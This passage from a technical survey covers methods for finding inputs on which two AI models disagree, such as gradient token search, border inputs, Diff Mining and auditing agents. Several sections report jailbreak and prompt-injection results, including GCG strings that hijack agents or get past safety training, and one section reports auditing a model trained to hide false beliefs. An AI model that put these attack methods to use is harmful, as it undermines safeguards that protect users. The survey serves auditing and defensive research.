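The success rates don't measure how large those differences are. The copies always chose their most probable token, so a probability of 0.501 in one and 0.499 in the other could produce opposite answers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues describe the successful prompts as lying in a narrow zone between safe and unsafe behavior. They checked that two copies in the same format gave identical outputs, which rules out random noise. But Wu and Xu found that a different batch size can also shift BF16 logits, and that change would probably flip the answers to some of these prompts too. The experiment is good evidence that gradients can find disagreements between near-copies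 that other searches miss, but weaker evidence that the number format substantially changes a model's behavior.

The closest example for independent pairs comes from Chen and colleagues, who optimize prompts as fingerprints to tell whether one model descends from another. Each prompt asks for a random letter from a to z, and the search chooses 50 tokens to put before this request so that a reference model picks a particular letter and an unrelated model does not. The objective is the gap between the two models' probabilities for that letter, computed over the 26 letters alone. Phi-4-mini was the unrelated model when the reference was Llama-3-8B or Qwen2.5-3B, and Qwen2.5-3B was the unrelated model when the reference was Phi-4-mini.

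The search ran for up to 100 rounds. Judging by the reported number of model runs, it shortlisted only three tokens per position, so it could score all 150 candidates on both models instead of sampling them. The reported results cover whether the prompts work on other models, but not how wide the gap between the original two became. They suggest that including the second model in the search matters, because without it, prompts optimized for Qwen2.5-3B sometimes also worked on Mistral-7B, an unrelated model. This was presumably because the search had found strings that hint at the letter to any reader.

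All these searches look for extremes, so they don't measure how common a disagreement is. *Model-diff* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses sampling instead. Its program starts from random tokens and keeps altering them to produce text that is fairly probable under one model. It then measures how much more or less probable the same text is under the other model, and corrects the counts so that every text in the chosen range of probability carries equal weight. On a toy problem with $10^8$ possible inputs, the estimated proportions were close to those from a full enumeration.

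GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium almost always assigned lower probabilities to each other's typical 25-token texts than to their own. For every 100 texts typical of the small model that the medium model rated less probable, it rated only about 2 more probable. Llama and Llama 2 showed a similar pattern. Such disagreement is evidently normal between two language models, even closely related ones, so finding some through a search is unremarkable. The sampled texts can still show where the models differ. Among the texts with the largest differences, those typical only of GPT-2 small included database records, while those typical only of GPT-2 medium included text about media decoders and computer hardware.

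## What a search costs and what cheaper methods find

A search over images runs easily on a laptop, while a search over tokens can take hours on a data-center GPU. Almost all of the difference comes from the candidates a token search has to test at every step.

It helps to count in forward passes, each of which is one run of a network on one input. *Claudini* (2026), which benchmarks token optimizers, uses a standard approximation for language models. A forward pass takes about $2N$ operations per token, where $N$ is the number of weights, and a backward pass takes $4N$. Computing a gradient needs one pass in each direction, so it costs as much as three forward passes. If a forward pass costs $F_1$ on one network and $F_2$ on the other, a search of $T$ steps costs

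$$C_{\text{image}} = 3T(F_1 + F_2), \qquad C_{\text{token}} = (3 + B)\,T(F_1 + F_2),$$

where $B$ is the number of candidates per step.

The following figures are illustrative. An image search of 20 steps on two networks of equal size takes the equivalent of $3 \times 20 \times 2 = 120$ forward passes. The true figure may be nearer 80, because half of the backward pass computes gradients for the weights, which a search can skip. A token search of 500 steps with $B = 512$ takes the equivalent of $515 \times 500 \times 2 = 515{,}000$ forward passes. For a model with 8 billion weights and candidates of 100 tokens, one forward pass takes $1.6 \times 10^{12}$ operations, so the token search takes about $8 \times 10^{17}$. At $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second, that is roughly 35 minutes.

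That speed is optimistic. Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) timed GCG on Llama-2-7B with 512 candidates per step in *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling*. Each step took 9.2 seconds on one A100 GPU, so 500 steps would take 77 minutes for one model and about two and a half hours for a pair. By their count, the GPU performed only about $2 \times 10^{13}$ operations per second. Running near-copies in 32-bit arithmetic, as recommended earlier, would slow the search further.

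Restarts and extra models multiply the bill. Ten models make 45 pairs:

| Job | Token search, forward passes | Time at the optimistic speed | Image search, forward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, one start | 515,000 | 34 minutes | 120 |
| One pair, ten starts | 5.2 million | 5.7 hours | 1,200 |
| All 45 pairs, ten starts each | 232 million | 10.7 days | 54,000 |

An asymmetric objective, such as $\mathrm{KL}(p\|q)$, doubles the figures in the last row because each pair must be searched in both directions. Comparing nine models with one trusted reference needs only nine pairs, but it will miss any flaw that the reference shares. The control pair needs the same search budget as the pair under study, or its lower divergence may only reflect a weaker search.

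### Cutting the bill

Scoring candidates takes 512 of every 515 forward passes, so reducing that work would save the most computation. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) describes a version of GCG that predicts the gradient instead of computing it, and runs faster with similar success rates. But exact gradients account for under 1% of the computation counted above, so predicting them could save much only in a search with few candidates per step.

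Probe sampling, the method that Zhao and colleagues propose, uses a small draft model to discard most candidates before the large model sees them. With their preferred settings, each step works as follows:

1. The draft model scores all 512 candidates.
2. The large model scores 32 of them, chosen at random.
3. The program compares how the two models rank those 32 and computes an agreement score $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
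4. The large model scores the draft model's best $(1-\alpha) \times 512/8$ candidates. The search keeps the best candidate that the large model has scored.

With GPT-2 as the draft model, $\alpha$ averaged 0.45, so the large model scored about 35 candidates in the last step and at most 67 in total. Probe sampling cut the time per step on Llama-2-7B from 9.2 to 2.6 seconds, a 3.5-fold speed-up. The search made the model comply with 81% of harmful requests, up from 69%. Adding simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse prompt to avoid getting stuck, raised the speed-up to 5.6-fold, although annealing without probe sampling already gave 3.4-fold. On Vicuna-7B, probe sampling alone gave only a 2.1-fold speed-up.

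It is unclear how much the draft model helped. Under the formula printed in the paper, two unrelated rankings would score 0.5 on average, slightly more than GPT-2 did. If the program used that formula, GPT-2's filter was no better than a random one, and the saving came only from testing fewer candidates. If it used the ordinary rank correlation, which averages 0 for unrelated rankings, GPT-2 was a useful guide. The choice of draft model did make a large difference, with success on a validation set ranging from 57% with Flan-T5 to 91% with a pruned version of Llama-2 itself. A comparison with a random subset of the same size would show how much the draft model contributed.

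Probe sampling may not work as well with two models. The draft model has to predict which candidates raise $D$, and a single small model can't do that, because its score for a prompt contains no information about how $A$ and $B$ differ. Two drafts could work if each shared the peculiarities of its own large model, as pruned versions might. For a near-copy pair this seems very unlikely to work, since the drafts would differ from their originals far more than the originals differ from each other. The random probe set can at least be used to check at every step whether the drafts' ranking by $D$ correlates with the true one.

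Lowering $B$ is a cruder way to reduce search time, and it works for any objective. In *Accelerating Suffix-Based Jailbreak Evaluation with Prefix-Shared KV Cache*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on Llama-3-8B and found that going from 64 to 16 candidates cut the time from 141 to 40 minutes and the success rate from 62% to 50%. At those rates, several narrow searches from different starts may succeed more often than one wide search in the same time.

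That paper mainly describes a way to save time and memory that still applies in full when the search uses a second model. A language model's internal results for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it. If all the candidates begin with the same text and differ only at the end, the program can process the shared beginning once and store the results in a KV cache. The usual method copies the cache for every candidate, which can exhaust the GPU's memory. Wang, Fu and colleagues keep one copy and expand it temporarily, one layer at a time. This made GCG between 1.56 and 2.04 times faster on five models without changing its success rate beyond normal variation. Across six search methods, it cut time by about 40% compared with no cache and memory by about 50% compared with the usual cache.

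The 40% saving is about what one would expect, since the shared request made up 41% of the tokens. It averaged 78 tokens, the changeable part had 20, and the target answer averaged 93. A two-model search that compares only next-token predictions has no target answer to process, so the reusable share would rise to about 80%. Each model needs its own cache, but the proportional saving is the same. The saving nearly disappears if the changeable tokens come first, as in the fingerprint prompts of Chen and colleagues.

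Early stopping also works for any objective. A search that succeeds at step 100 of 500 uses a fifth of the compute of a full search. Stopping early saves the most on pairs that disagree easily and nothing on pairs that never disagree. DeepXplore's step counts rose as its networks became more similar, so near-copies and well-matched control pairs will probably use most of the compute.

Not every restart has to run to the end. The method in *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) uses a fixed budget for many short runs, keeps each run's final prompt, and continues only from the most promising. With two models, the obvious way to judge how promising a prompt is would be $D$ itself.

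### Token optimizers at equal compute

Published speed-ups are hard to compare because papers use different models, compute limits and settings. *Claudini* limited each of 33 existing optimizers to $10^{17}$ operations, about an eighth of the operation count above. Each had to find 15 tokens that would make a model produce ten randomly chosen tokens. The table shows the loss averaged over five models. A lower loss means that the model gives the ten chosen tokens more probability.

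| Optimizer | How it searches | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| I-GCG with LSGM | GCG with several refinements | 3.23 |
| Probe sampling | GCG with a draft model | 4.10 |
| GCG | Gradient shortlist, exact scoring | 4.43 |
| PGD for tokens | Adjustable weights over the vocabulary | 4.44 |
| AutoPrompt | Gradient shortlist, one position per step | 9.24 |
| GBDA | A probability for each token at each position | 11.01 |
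| PEZ | Continuous vectors, rounded to tokens | 11.21 |
| Four gradient-free methods | Random changes, keeping improvements | 10.51–15.73 |

Gradients are clearly worth the extra compute here. The best gradient-free method did worse than every method in the top half of the full ranking. The task may favor gradients, though, because ten random tokens have no meaning for a search to exploit, and the benchmark removed the parts of each method that were specific to getting around safety training.

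Probe sampling's advantage over GCG is modest given its speed-up, which suggests that running GCG for longer brings diminishing returns. Tuning GCG's settings helped more, lowering the loss from 4.43 to 3.26, almost as low as the best untuned method's. AI agents then wrote new optimizers, mostly by recombining and tuning published ones, and the best of these averaged a loss of 1.85. It therefore makes sense to set aside some of a large search's budget for tuning.

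The PGD result is the most relevant to a pair of models because PGD's weights over the vocabulary, like GBDA's, can be used as input to both models at once. The results for PEZ and GBDA made continuous methods look unpromising for text, but PGD matches GCG with the same total compute because each step takes so little that it can run many more of them. All of these results come from single models, so the ranking could change when the objective is a difference between two models.

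### Hill climbing on images

Gradients are much less necessary for image classifiers. *Generating Adversarial Inputs Using A Black-box Differential Technique* (Matos Júnior, Cordeiro and colleagues, 2020) introduces DAEGEN, a program that uses only the two networks' outputs. It sets a random pixel to a random value and keeps the change if it improves a score. The score is the difference between the outputs minus a penalty for moving away from the original image. DAEGEN stops when it finds an input on which the networks disagree or runs out of queries.

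The researchers compared DAEGEN with the three versions of DeepXplore on handwritten digits and on steering from road images. They allowed DAEGEN up to 50,000 queries per image. The distance column measures how far the altered image is from the original.

| Task | Method | Success | Average time | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepXplore, lighting | 73% | 5.6 s | 14.0 |
| Digits | DeepXplore, one rectangle | 83% | 6.5 s | 5.0 |
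| Digits | DeepXplore, small dark patches | 62% | 7.3 s | 1.0 |
| Digits | DAEGEN | 100% | 0.4 s | 6.7 |
| Steering | DeepXplore, lighting | 37% | 11.0 s | 90.1 |
| Steering | DeepXplore, one rectangle | 93% | 8.7 s | 60.7 |
| Steering | DeepXplore, small dark patches | 7% | 9.3 s | 25.8 |
| Steering | DAEGEN | 100% | 4.9 s | 7.1 |

Unlike DeepXplore, DAEGEN could alter any pixel independently, as DIVA could, and didn't have to raise neuron coverage. The comparison therefore doesn't show that random changes beat gradients. DeepXplore's settings probably also affected the comparison, since Pei and colleagues' own lighting searches had succeeded on at least 86% of road images.

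A second experiment used 100 photographs and five ImageNet classifiers. DAEGEN succeeded in 99.2% of cases with an average of 950 queries. Simba and Tremba, which also use no gradients, attacked one network and then checked whether another disagreed. Simba succeeded in 73.1% of cases with about 559 queries, and Tremba in 76.9% with about 424. So a joint objective helps even without gradients, as it did with gradients in DIVA's experiments on near-copies.

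Even if each query counts as one forward pass, 950 queries are about eight times the 120 passes of a 20-step gradient search. That is still very little compute on small classifiers, so hill climbing is a good choice when the weights aren't available. Gradient-free methods work less well on text, where random search and mutation did far worse than the two-model version of GCG in the PrecisionDiff experiment.

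### Inputs on which two tokens tie

Some disagreements between near-copies take very little effort to find. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) wanted to detect when a company quietly alters a model it serves over the internet. They look for border inputs, which are prompts where two tokens tie as the most likely next token. Suppose a small change to the weights raises one of the tied logits by 0.01. At the usual temperature of 1, that token's share of the pair's probability rises only from 0.5 to 0.5025. At a temperature of 0.001, which divides every logit by 0.001 before softmax, it rises to 0.99995.

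Their theory makes this precise. If the weights move slightly in direction $h$, the ease of detecting the move from sampled answers depends on

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2 = \frac{1}{\tau^2}\, h^\top J_z^\top \,\Sigma\, J_z\, h,$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature, $J_z$ contains the rates at which the logits change with the weights, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix $F$ from the earlier approximation to KL divergence, computed at temperature $\tau$. When one token leads, $\Sigma$ shrinks toward zero faster than $1/\tau^2$ grows, so a low temperature hides the change. When two tokens tie, $\Sigma$ stays away from zero and the ratio grows without limit for almost every direction $h$.

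Rounding and small variations between runs make exact ties common in practice, though in theory they should never occur, so a simple search can find them. The program sends random short prompts three times each at temperature 0 and keeps any prompt that gets different answers as a border input. Among 131 commercially hosted models, 76% had at least one border input in the first 2,000 prompts, not counting models that gave a visible answer only with extra reasoning. For most of the services tested, finding one took fewer than 1,500 requests.

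To check for a change, the program sends five border inputs three times each. The researchers tested this on nine models with up to 9 billion weights, which they altered by fine-tuning, pruning or adding noise. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of changed from unchanged models, the method scored 0.87 after a single step of fine-tuning and 0.9 overall. Hourly checks cost $2.20 a year, compared with $67 for the closest method that also used only output tokens, which scored 0.88. In 23 days of monitoring 53 hosted models, the method flagged eight lasting changes. The provider's public record confirmed one of them, the replacement of a Mistral model with a different model.

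A border input shows that something changed, but not what. The flipped answer is usually an arbitrary token, and the change behind it may be harmless. Border inputs also don't help with independent pairs, because knowing that a prompt was a border input for one model barely helped predict whether it was one for a different model. For near-copies, they are a useful baseline for gradient search. Random prompts can already find near-ties that a small change will break, so a gradient search that returns only near-ties isn't worth the extra compute.

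### Reading logit differences on ordinary text

In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) try to identify what fine-tuning taught a model from small logit shifts on text unrelated to the new behavior. They run the original and fine-tuned models on 1,000 ordinary passages and, at each of the first 30 positions in a passage, list the 100 tokens whose logits fine-tuning raised the most. They then count how often each token appears in these lists and read the 100 most frequent.

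For two 8-billion-weight models, this takes about $10^{15}$ operations, less than 1/800 as many as one token search. At the same optimistic speed, it would finish in under three seconds.

The hardest test used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that earlier researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about reward models, the programs that score answers during training. One belief was that reward models prefer recipes containing chocolate, even when it doesn't suit the dish. The model had then been trained to hide these beliefs. Diff Mining's list included "chocolate", "Kotlin" and "aluminum", and Kocher and colleagues connect its tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. With Spanish or multilingual passages, the list included color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

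That one-third figure is somewhat generous, because the researchers matched tokens to beliefs they already knew. They counted "JavaScript" as a sign of the belief that reward models penalize semicolons in JavaScript, but an auditor who saw only the token would struggle to guess that belief. Results from other tests partly offset this weakness. An AI agent that could question both models identified the subject of fine-tuning better with the token list than without it. The method also outperformed a competing method based on internal activations, even when the fine-tuning data contained twice as much ordinary text as relevant text.

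The method seems to work because it counts over thousands of positions. When *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* examined single positions with high KL divergence in ordinary answers, it found mostly low-level differences. A variant of Diff Mining groups tokens that tend to rise together. On a model fine-tuned on invented facts about cake baking and Python comments, it separated baking words from programming words, except for one "Cake" among the programming words.

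Diff Mining produces lists of words for an auditor to investigate, but it does not find an input on which the models disagree. It requires a shared tokenizer. It also depends on the two models being similar, because independent models differ in many uninteresting ways that would probably fill the lists with noise. It would also miss a behavior that leaves no trace until its trigger appears.

### Models that write the questions

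Another approach uses a language model to write the inputs. In *Differences That Matter*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) trained one to test models that answer questions about images. Their auditor, AuditDM, takes a picture and writes either a difficult question about it or instructions for changing it. The target model and one or more reference models then answer, and the auditor receives a reward of 1 if the answers differ in meaning and 0 if they don't. Reinforcement learning makes rewarded attempts more likely.

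The researchers trained the auditor for 1,000 steps, then gave it 20,000 pairs of images and questions from an existing dataset and had it produce a new pair from each. PaliGemma2-3B made a confirmed mistake on 91.1% of the new pairs, compared with 21.4% when the auditor was untrained. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 supplied the reference answers, and people checked the cases where those two disagreed. The questions are readable, so the mistakes are easy to group. The 28-billion-weight version of PaliGemma2 was worse than the 3-billion one at counting and recognizing colors, and more prone to describing things that weren't there.

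The auditor needs only the target's answers, and producing each new question takes little compute once training is over. Producing data on a large scale still takes a lot. Liu, Mao and colleagues ran eight H100 GPUs for about five days, or about 960 GPU-hours, to generate images and questions for improving one 4-billion-weight model. The same compute would be enough for over 1,600 of the token searches described above.

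The training rule also has a blind spot. It compares each attempt's reward $s$ with the rewards of other attempts in the same group:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{s - \text{mean}}{\text{standard deviation} + \varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If no attempt in the group causes a disagreement, every reward is 0, every advantage is 0, and the auditor learns nothing. The method can make a known kind of failure much more frequent, but it has to stumble on that failure first. A trigger that appears once in a million questions would almost certainly escape it.

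Google DeepMind's diffing agents need no training. An agent sends prompts to two models, reads the answers, forms a hypothesis and tests it with more prompts. It has at most ten turns, with up to five samples per prompt. The researchers instruct it to assume that the models are identical until it has strong evidence otherwise, and they run 50 agents from different starting prompts. If each turn uses one prompt, the agents collect at most 5,000 answers from the two models. For 8-billion-weight models and 400 tokens per exchange, generating these answers takes about 4% as many operations as one token search, not counting the agents' use of a larger model.

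On real pairs, the agents found differences that a developer would want to know about. When asked for a story about a brave member of some profession, Gemini 3 Flash always wrote about a man, often named Elias Thorne, while Gemini 2.5 Flash varied the character's sex and name. Gemini 2.5 Flash also misread some Python code, apparently because it treated a line break as a space and missed an indentation error. When the two models were the same, the agents rarely reported a difference.

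The researchers also planted differences, such as answering in French whenever the prompt had fewer than 30 words. One agent inferred that the switch to French happened below about 175 characters, which is very close. Agents were generally better at identifying the behavior than the trigger. In one case, a spelling mistake triggered British spelling, but none of the 50 starting prompts contained one. The agent instead reported an unrelated difference in how the models described themselves. With subtler planted behaviors, such as a different indentation style in Python, agents that compared two models almost always did better than agents that saw only one. This supports comparing models, whether or not gradients supply the prompts.

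### When gradients are worth the price

For images, the computation a search requires is rarely an obstacle. Anyone with both networks' weights can run a 20-step search in less time than it takes to set up an alternative.

For language models, the money for one token search could instead pay for a next-token comparison on about 257,000 ordinary prompts of the same length. If one prompt in 50,000 provokes the behavior, that sample should contain about five readable examples. Gradient search starts to look worthwhile when the behavior is much rarer than one in 250,000. For example, a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion two-token triggers, so finding a particular one by random guessing would cost around 4,000 times as much as the search.

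Even when a trigger is rare, gradients help only if part of it raises $D$ a little on its own. If $D$ stays flat until both tokens are in place, the gradient's shortlist is no better than chance. The experiments on pairs of language models don't show how often part of a real trigger raises $D$. Models with known triggers would be a good place to measure this before spending compute on a search on an unknown pair.

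The choice of method also depends on how much the auditor can already guess. Agents and trained auditors are good at exploring subjects that their starting prompts suggest, but poor at finding behavior that no sensible person would think to ask about. Gradient search doesn't depend on such guesses, but it requires both models' weights. For a near-copy pair, it makes sense to begin with Diff Mining, which takes seconds, and then give the tokens it finds to a set of diffing agents. For an independent pair, the agents can start without those tokens. A gradient search can then start from the prompts on which the agents found the models furthest apart, and also from unrelated text in case the agents searched the wrong subjects.

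## Whether divergent inputs work on other models

A successful search ends with an input on which $A$ and $B$ disagree, but it doesn't show which of the two is unusual, or whether a small change to either would remove the disagreement. Running the input on other networks helps with both. Researchers call this testing for transfer, a word that covers three different questions:

- Does the input also separate $A$ from a third network that took no part in the search?
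- Does it still work on a descendant of $A$, such as a fine-tuned or quantized copy?
- Does it move $B$ along with $A$, which spoils the search?

In the table, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are held-out networks, which played no part in the search, and $A'$ is a descendant of $A$.

| Result | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| $A$ differs from $B$, $C_1$ and $C_2$, which agree | The peculiarity is probably $A$'s |
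| $B$ differs from $A$, $C_1$ and $C_2$, which agree | The peculiarity is probably $B$'s |
| $A$ agrees with $C_1$, and $B$ with $C_2$ | The input may have no single right answer, or the networks may fall into two families |
| All four give different answers | The input probably resembles nothing the networks learned |
| $A$ differs from the others, and $A'$ answers like $A$ | The peculiarity survived the change that produced $A'$ |
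| $A$ differs from the others, and $A'$ answers like them | $A$ was close to a tie, or the change removed the behavior |
| $A$ and $B$ both change their answers and still agree | The input exploits something they share |

One input isn't enough to establish any of these patterns. If $C_1$ and $C_2$ each gave $A$'s answer or $B$'s at random, both would give $B$'s a quarter of the time.

The held-out networks also need to be reasonably unrelated to $B$, or their agreement with it means little. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that transfer depends strongly on the pair of networks, including whether they share an architecture, pretraining or training data. It warns that an attack may fail on a second detector that isn't robust because the two detectors are a poor match.

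### Why adversarial examples transfer

An image optimized to fool one classifier often fools others too. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain this with a first-order approximation. Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of the two networks' errors with respect to the input. An attack on $A$ alone that can move the input a distance $\varepsilon$ moves it along $g_A$, which raises $B$'s error by about

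$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g_A \cdot g_B}{\|g_A\|} = \varepsilon\,\|g_B\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients. Transfer is therefore strong when $B$ is sensitive to its input and the two gradients point in similar directions. Two random directions in a space of 150,000 pixel values typically have a cosine of only about 0.003, so appreciable transfer means that training has given the networks something in common. In the experiments, attacks did transfer better between networks whose gradients were better aligned. They transferred worse when the first network's error surface was so irregular that its peaks moved each time the network was retrained on fresh data.

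The usual explanation for aligned gradients is that networks learn the same features. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by Ilyas and colleagues that different models tend to learn similar non-robust features, which are patterns that help predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimated that adversarial inputs span a space of about 25 dimensions, a significant fraction of which two models share. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) offers a newer explanation. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts overlap, and a change aimed at one disturbs others.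 Networks with similar overlaps would then have similar weaknesses.

Some evidence suggests that gradient alignment causes transfer rather than merely accompanying it. *Evolving Architectures with Gradient Misalignment toward Low Adversarial Transferability* (Operiano, Pora and colleagues, 2021) describes networks trained with a penalty for aligning their gradients with a reference network's. Far fewer of the reference network's adversarial examples worked on them, although their accuracy on ordinary images was comparable. The penalty worked much better when the architecture could change as well.

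Many divergent inputs do not transfer, however. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that inputs produced by ordinary projected gradient ascent transferred only weakly between standard classifiers but better between adversarially trained ones, even when their architectures differed. According to *Defense That Attacks* (2025), changes optimized on a standard network tend to exploit details peculiar to that network, while those optimized on an adversarially trained network disrupt visual concepts that many networks use. Examples do transfer well between closely related standard networks, such as DenseNet121 and DenseNet201.

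DIVA's near-copies fit this account, since attacks on the copy alone usually transferred to the original, most reliably after adversarial training.

*Improving Adversarial Transferability via Intermediate-level Perturbation Decay* (2023) reports that two networks' gradients may become increasingly different after the first few steps of an attack, so $B$ is likely to follow $A$ most closely at the start of a search.

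### How a divergence objective cancels shared effects

The same approximation shows what changes when the search includes $B$. Suppose that $D = s_A - s_B$, where each $s$ is a network's score for the same class, and now let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be the gradients of these scores. Suppose also that both gradients have length $g$ and that the cosine between them is $r$. The search moves along $g_A - g_B$, and

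$$(g_A - g_B)\cdot(g_A + g_B) = \|g_A\|^2 - \|g_B\|^2 = 0.$$

To first order, the step therefore leaves $s_A + s_B$ unchanged. Anything that would raise both scores equally cancels out, so only the difference between the networks guides the search.

For a step of length $\varepsilon$, a search on $A$ alone raises $s_A$ by $\varepsilon g$ and $s_B$ by $\varepsilon g r$, leaving a gap of $\varepsilon g(1-r)$. The joint search raises $s_A$ by $\varepsilon g\sqrt{(1-r)/2}$ and lowers $s_B$ by the same amount, for a gap of $\varepsilon g\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. If $r = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon g = 1$, the gap is 0.10 for the search on $A$ alone and 0.45 for the joint search. The advantage grows as the networks become more alike, which helps explain why joint searches did so much better on near-copies. The cancellation is only partial when $B$'s score has a weight below 1, as it sometimes did in DIVA.

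An input that separates $A$ from $B$ may not separate $A$ from other networks. Consider a third network whose gradient also has length $g$ and has the same cosine $r$ with both $g_A$ and $g_B$. The step doesn't change this network's score, so its score ends up halfway between those of $A$ and $B$. In this symmetrical case, $A$ and $B$ contribute equally to the disagreement.

### Searching against several reference models

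To find what is peculiar to $A$, the search can subtract the average score of $K$ reference networks:

$$D(x) = s_A(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} s_{B_k}(x).$$

If every pair of networks has the same cosine $r$, a step of length $\varepsilon$ raises $s_A$ by $\varepsilon g\sqrt{(1-r)K/(K+1)}$ and lowers each reference's score by $1/K$ as much. The rise in $s_A$ makes up half of the gap with one reference and 80% with four. A held-out network's score again does not change, so the gap between it and $A$ equals the rise in $s_A$. The table gives that gap for $\varepsilon g = 1$.

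| Alignment $r$ | Search on $A$ alone | One reference | Four references | Eighteen references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

A joint search separates $A$ from held-out networks better than a search on $A$ alone only when $r$ is greater than $1/(K+1)$. When networks have little in common, adding a single reference can make the separation worse, because half the effort goes into pushing that reference away from the other networks. Real networks are neither linear nor equally alike, so these numbers are only a guide, but they suggest that a few references help and that the benefit then levels off.

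When the objective subtracts the average reference score, one reference's score can rise with $A$'s as long as the others fall far enough to compensate. Subtracting the highest reference score instead prevents this compensation, but then only one reference contributes to the gradient at each step.

Testing on held-out networks is essential, because the search can exploit quirks of the reference networks as well as those of $A$. It makes sense to choose the held-out networks before searching and to use them only once. If someone generates a thousand inputs and keeps the ten that work on $C_1$, the success of those ten on $C_1$ is no longer evidence that they work on other models.

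Earlier work on ordinary attacks gives some reason to expect that results will carry over. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018) notes that an example optimized to fool five models is more likely to fool a sixth. The best test of an objective that rewards effects on some networks and penalizes them on others is by Lukas, Zhang and Kerschbaum (2019), in *Deep Neural Network Fingerprinting by Conferrable Adversarial Examples*. They wanted to tell whether somebody had stolen a classifier by training a copy on its answers. For this they needed conferrable examples, which are images that the original and its copies misclassify in the same way but that independently trained networks do not. The score for an image $x$ and wrong class $t$ is

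$$\text{Confer}(x, t) = T_{\text{copies}}(x, t)\,\big(1 - T_{\text{independent}}(x, t)\big),$$

where each $T$ is the share of networks in that group that answer $t$. These shares have no useful gradient, so the search used the networks' average outputs instead. It ran on the original classifier, 18 copies trained on the original's answers, and 18 independent networks trained on the true labels of CIFAR-10.

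The scores were nearly perfect on the networks used in the search but much lower on new ones. With the smallest permitted change to the image, new copies gave the wrong answer in 85% of cases and new independent networks in 42%, for a score of 0.49. With the largest, the figures were 98% and 75%, and the score fell to 0.24. Even 36 extra networks didn't prevent the search from overfitting, and larger changes made the images fool both kinds of network more often.

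Lukas and colleagues suggest two reasons why the independent networks gave the chosen wrong answer so often, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. The search favored natural confusions such as cat and dog, and the networks had all trained on the same data. Independent networks trained on a different collection of images gave the chosen answer much less often.

Still, a test based on a set of 100 of these images perfectly separated new copies from new independent networks. An older method, which used images near the original's decision boundary, did little better than chance. The images also kept working on fine-tuned and pruned versions of the original, but they mostly failed on copies made with adversarial training, which gave the chosen wrong answer only 15% of the time.

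### When optimized prompts transfer between language models

Most studies of transfer between language models test prompts that make a model ignore its safety training or its user's instructions. These prompts are meant to work on every model, so the results show how much transfer a divergence search has to overcome.

Inputs optimized on one model work much more often on other models from the same family than on models from other families. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) used GCG on Qwen3-4B to find strings that hijack an AI agent, then tried the strings on seven other models. They worked about 22% to 36% of the time on other Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, strings optimized over many tasks at once worked 7.7% of the time, and strings optimized on a single task worked 1.9%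 of the time.

Researchers can measure how similar two models are without knowing their history. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, gave 10,000 harmless prompts to 20 open models. For each prompt, they listed the 100 others that a model represented most similarly, then measured how much these lists overlapped between models. They also tested all 380 source–target pairs of models on 10,329 prompts meant to get around safety training, most of which came from standard strategies rather than gradient search. How well a prompt worked on one model always predicted its success on a very similar model well, but did so only sometimes for dissimilar models.

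Angell and colleagues then made models more alike by training one on another's answers to harmless requests. Prompts optimized on the trained model worked better on the model it had imitated than they had before this training. Imitation can therefore pass on weaknesses that never appear in the training data, as it did with the stolen image classifiers. In a divergence search, a reference model trained on $A$'s answers may share the behavior the search is meant to find.

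Transfer can also work better in one direction than the other. Ball and colleagues used GCG to find 10,000 strings on each of four models. Strings found on Llama 3.2, which was harder to attack, worked better on Qwen than Qwen's did on Llama 3.2. Strings transferred best when they pushed a model's internal activations furthest from a direction associated with refusing. An input may therefore fail on $C$ only because it doesn't push $C$'s activations far enough.

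Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that prompts optimized on a pretrained model worked significantly better on its fine-tuned versions than prompts optimized on unrelated models did. Fine-tuning evidently leaves much of a model's response to strange inputs unchanged.

### Fingerprints for language models

The best evidence that a prompt can be specific to one language model comes from fingerprinting, which tries to identify the model behind a service from its answers. A good fingerprint works on that model and models derived from it, but not on unrelated models.

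In *TRAP*, Gubri, Ulmer and colleagues (2024) asked a model for a random number and used GCG to find a string of tokens that made it give a number chosen in advance. The search maximized the probability of that answer on this reference model and used no second model. They optimized 100 strings for each of three models and collected ten answers per string. To count false positives, they tried the strings on the other nine models in a group of ten, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The false positive rate in their table is the larger of the observed rate and the rate expected from guessing.

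| Reference model | Digits | True positives | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 3 | 99.3% | 0.83% |
| | 4 | 95.2% | 0.20% |
| | 5 | 76.8% | 0.001% |
| Guanaco-7B | 3 | 100% | 0.81% |
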